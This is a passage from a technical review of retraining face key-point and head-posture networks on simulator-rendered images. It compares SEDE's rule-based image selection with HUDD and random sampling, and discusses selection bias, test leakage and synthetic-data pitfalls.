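### Retraining on images from SEDE's rules

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* provides the most relevant measurements. The researchers rendered 50 new images for each SEDE rule, which gave 450 for the key-point network and 350 and 500 for the two head-posture networks. They added 5% of the simulated images and all the real photographs from the earlier training, then continued training each network from its existing weights.

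They compared this with choosing the same number of new images in two other ways: rendering faces with random settings, and using HUDD, the clustering method that SEDE uses in its first step. HUDD can't produce rules, so it searches a stock of random images and picks the 50 closest to the centre of each cluster. The table gives the accuracy on real photographs before retraining and the average change after it, in percentage points, over ten repeats.

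| Network | Accuracy before | Random images | Images picked by HUDD | Images from SEDE's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key-points | 80.06% | -2.65 | -0.11 | +6.07 |
| Head posture, simpler simulator | 51.65% | -7.32 | -5.85 | +4.50 |
| Head posture, detailed simulator | 51.03% | +4.54 | +9.62 | +18.65 |

SEDE's images were better in all three cases, and the differences were statistically significant. Adding images without a good way of choosing them made two of the networks worse. The researchers suspect that the simpler simulator rarely produces difficult images by chance, so easy ones became over-represented. But the retraining also dropped 95% of the old simulated images, which could have harmed the networks by itself. Retraining on the same reduced mixture without any new images would have separated the two effects.

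The gains are probably too high, because in each of the ten repeats the researchers trained three networks and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test photographs. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the accuracy of retrained networks has a standard deviation of 3 points, this selection adds about 2.5 points, more than half of the 4.50-point gain. Part of that increase is real, because one of the three networks may truly be better, and part is luck with these particular photographs. Averaging over the ten repeats doesn't remove the bias, because it affects every repeat. The researchers selected networks in the same way for random images and HUDD, so the comparison between methods is much less biased than the comparison with the original network.

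Another problem is that SEDE apparently learned its rules from the network's failures on the same photographs that were later used to measure its accuracy. For the head-posture networks, these are 500 photographs of one person. A gain of 18.65 points means the network got about 93 more of them right, but some of this may be specific to that person's face and movements. HUDD is the fairest comparison because it starts from the same clusters and so had the same advantage, which random images did not. SEDE still leads HUDD by 6 to 10 points.

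A cleaner experiment would divide the photographs into three groups, with each person's photographs all in the same group. It would derive the rules from the failures in the first group, use the second to choose which retrained network to keep, and use the third to measure that network's accuracy.

The gain of 6.07 points for the key-point network is based on average errors, so it doesn't show whether retraining fixed the key-points that had failed.

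### New variety may matter more than precise targeting

Fahmy and colleagues had earlier tested HUDD's choice of images on six networks. Retraining a key-point network with the images HUDD chose raised its accuracy from 44.99% to 75.23%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen images and retraining with those raised it to 73.83%, so HUDD's selection accounted for only 1.40 of the 30.24 points gained. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two simple alternatives by 0.30 to 2.08 points.

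For the key-point network, the new images showed two 3D faces that were missing from the training data, so almost any selection of them would have added something the network hadn't seen. When a network is already good, targeting can still prevent a loss of accuracy. HUDD's images raised a gaze network's accuracy of 95.95% by 0.28 points, while the alternatives lowered it by 0.18 and 0.15 points.

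IEE should therefore compare its rules with a simple alternative in any trial. If 500 images of new faces in random postures improve the network's accuracy on key-point 26 as much as 500 images from the worst leaves of that key-point's tree, the tree has added little to the retraining, although it may still help assess risk.

Other evidence favours broad targets. *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the language, starts from one image in which a detector mistook a single car for three. The researchers varied the scene in several ways to find out what mattered, then replaced 10% of the 4,000 training images with new ones and retrained. They measured precision, the share of detections that are correct, on general road scenes.

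| Replacement images | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82.9% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image | 78.7% |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% |
| Cars close to the camera at any angle | 87.4% |

The broad description worked best, and slight variants of one failure made the detector worse. The researchers attribute both results to overfitting, meaning the network learned details of the new images instead of the general problem. The share of cars found fell slightly in every case, from 92.7% to 91.6% with the most successful replacement.

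### From a leaf to a training set

Before rendering any training images, an engineer should check whether the error can be fixed. A person can mark the key-point in 50 images from the leaf without seeing its true position. If the person is also far off because a shadow covers the mouth, more images like these will teach the network little beyond a typical position for the mouth. That may still be worthwhile when the error is most of a face's height, but it won't bring the error below 0.05. If the person places the point easily, retraining has a better chance. The same images can show whether the recorded position is wrong, as it was when IEE's skin textures and meshes were misaligned. Training on wrong positions would teach the network to make errors.

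The next step is to sample new images inside the leaf's limits, which is much faster than sampling at random. If the network fails on one random image in 375, finding 100 failures takes about 37,500 images, or more than 60 hours at six seconds each. If it fails on 40% of the images within a rule, finding 100 failures takes 250 images and 25 minutes. The images on which the network succeeds should stay in the training set, because training on them discourages changes to what it already gets right.

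Keeping strictly to the rule is risky when choosing training images. If every new image shows face 9, the network may learn how face 9 looks when it nods without learning about nodding in general. The engineer should include other faces, go several degrees beyond each limit, and vary the light. Testing needs different images, so this doesn't conflict with the aim of finding failures. *SPHINX* (2026) adds a useful check for driving scenes. A language model plans a scene around a diagnosed failure, and a program turns the plan into instructions for a simulator, for instance in Scenic. The method repairs or rejects scenes that can't run, are physically impossible, or have lost the condition behind the failure. An equivalent check for faces would reject impossible postures and images in which the head hides the key-point.

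Existing images are sometimes enough to improve a network. *GH-ESD* (2025) improves a detector's performance on bicycles by giving more weight in training to images that match a known weakness, a bicycle partly hidden by a person. This takes little effort, but it needs enough matching images. If IEE's 18,120 training images were spread evenly over the ten faces and the tested angles, only about 45 would satisfy the proposed rule for key-point 26. To make up 5% of the training, each would have to count about 21 times, and the network could memorise them. If a simulator is available, rendering new images seems better.

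### Mixing new images with old ones

Training only on failures can make a network forget what it already does well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *SafeFix* to an earlier method that retrains on images the network got wrong. They instead add their new images to the full original training set.

*Scenic* suggests that few new images are needed. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 250 of 5,000 training images (5%) with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Over eight training runs, average precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while on the original kind of scene it barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%. The best share for key-points might well be different.

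SEDE's retraining used more new images, which made up about 7% of the mixture for the key-point network, 18% for one head-posture network and 27% for the other. The researchers suggest using at most about twice as many simulated images as photographs, because with far more, the network may learn features that real faces don't have, such as unnaturally regular shapes.

Small losses elsewhere can cancel the benefit. Take the invented ordinary driver from the risk calculation, who spends 0.5% of the time in a posture where 60% of images are severe mispredictions. The rate for all other postures together is about 1.4%, and the overall rate is 1.7%. Suppose that retraining lowers the 60% to 20% but raises the 1.4% to 1.7%. The overall rate becomes

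$$0.005 \times 0.20 + 0.995 \times 0.017 \approx 0.018$$

so the driver is slightly worse off. A rise of only 0.2 points in the other postures is enough to use up the whole gain. For a rise that small to exceed twice its standard error, the engineer might need about 30,000 test images, or 50 hours of rendering. Running the old and new networks on the same images reduces the number, because much of the random variation is then common to both.

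The check has to cover all 27 key-points. Training on lowered heads to improve the mouth could disturb an eyelid point.

*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar routine for a system that reads documents. The developers look for recurring errors in the training documents only, and generate variants that keep whatever made those documents difficult. They mix the variants with ordinary data at a preset ratio and retrain the model. They then test it on a fixed set of hard cases and check separately whether it has become worse on other material. They keep all pages from one source, with their near-duplicates and any synthetic variants, on the same side of the split between training and test data. IEE could apply the same principle by reserving some 3D faces and search runs for testing from the start.

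### Synthetic images in place of photographs

Image generators can produce training pictures where no simulator exists. Xu and colleagues look for attributes that are rare and that the network often gets wrong. Red hair, for example, would qualify if it appeared in 3% of portraits and the network were right on only 60% of those, compared with 85% overall. They then edit ordinary training photographs to add the attribute and leave the rest unchanged. A vision-language model checks that each edit worked and that the original label still applies. They tested the method on a lipstick detector trained on 80,000 portraits and on a ten-class set of objects. They report fewer errors on the rare cases and no new weaknesses.

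Editing an image is more likely to make key-point labels wrong than labels like "wearing lipstick". Changing the hair colour doesn't move the corner of the mouth, so its marked position stays correct, but changing a happy expression to a sad one, an edit Xu and colleagues also use, moves it, and someone would have to mark the new position by hand. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends marking positions by hand when a simulator can't report the true ones. It argues that this still costs less than collecting photographs, because the search has picked out images likely to cause failures.

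Success on synthetic images is not enough to show that the network has improved. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears with several image generators. Within each generator, errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together over 90 measurements, and for the best generator one explained up to 92% of the variation in the other. This gives some support for comparing networks on synthetic images, but the study also found that a network can do well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, and that no selection based only on synthetic images would reveal this. IEE would therefore need real, hand-marked photographs that satisfy the rule, even if it trained entirely on rendered faces.

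### Growing the tree again

The old rules describe the network before retraining, so they may not hold for the retrained one. As a quick first check, the engineer can run the retrained network on the 3,854 images from the original search. These images already have true key-point positions, so the engineer doesn't need to render new ones and can fit new trees to the new errors within minutes. None of these images should have been used for retraining.

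This check can miss new failures because the old search concentrated on postures where the old network performed poorly. Retraining may have created a weakness in postures that the search rarely covered. A new search takes another night. If it finds large errors just outside the limits used for the new training images, the sample was probably too narrow.

To compare the two networks fairly, the engineer should also render one new set of images that satisfy the rule, keep it out of training, and run both networks on it. New errors should not be compared with the old leaf means, because the means of the worst leaves are probably too high.

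Repeating the cycle makes sense as long as it finds errors that training can fix. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) builds such repetition into training by generating new images that are difficult for the network whenever its accuracy on a validation set stops rising. Choosing images by difficulty alone is risky for key-points, though, because a mouth in deep shadow will stay difficult however often it appears. A loop that keeps choosing the images with the largest errors would fill the training set with such cases, so someone has to look at each new batch before adding it.
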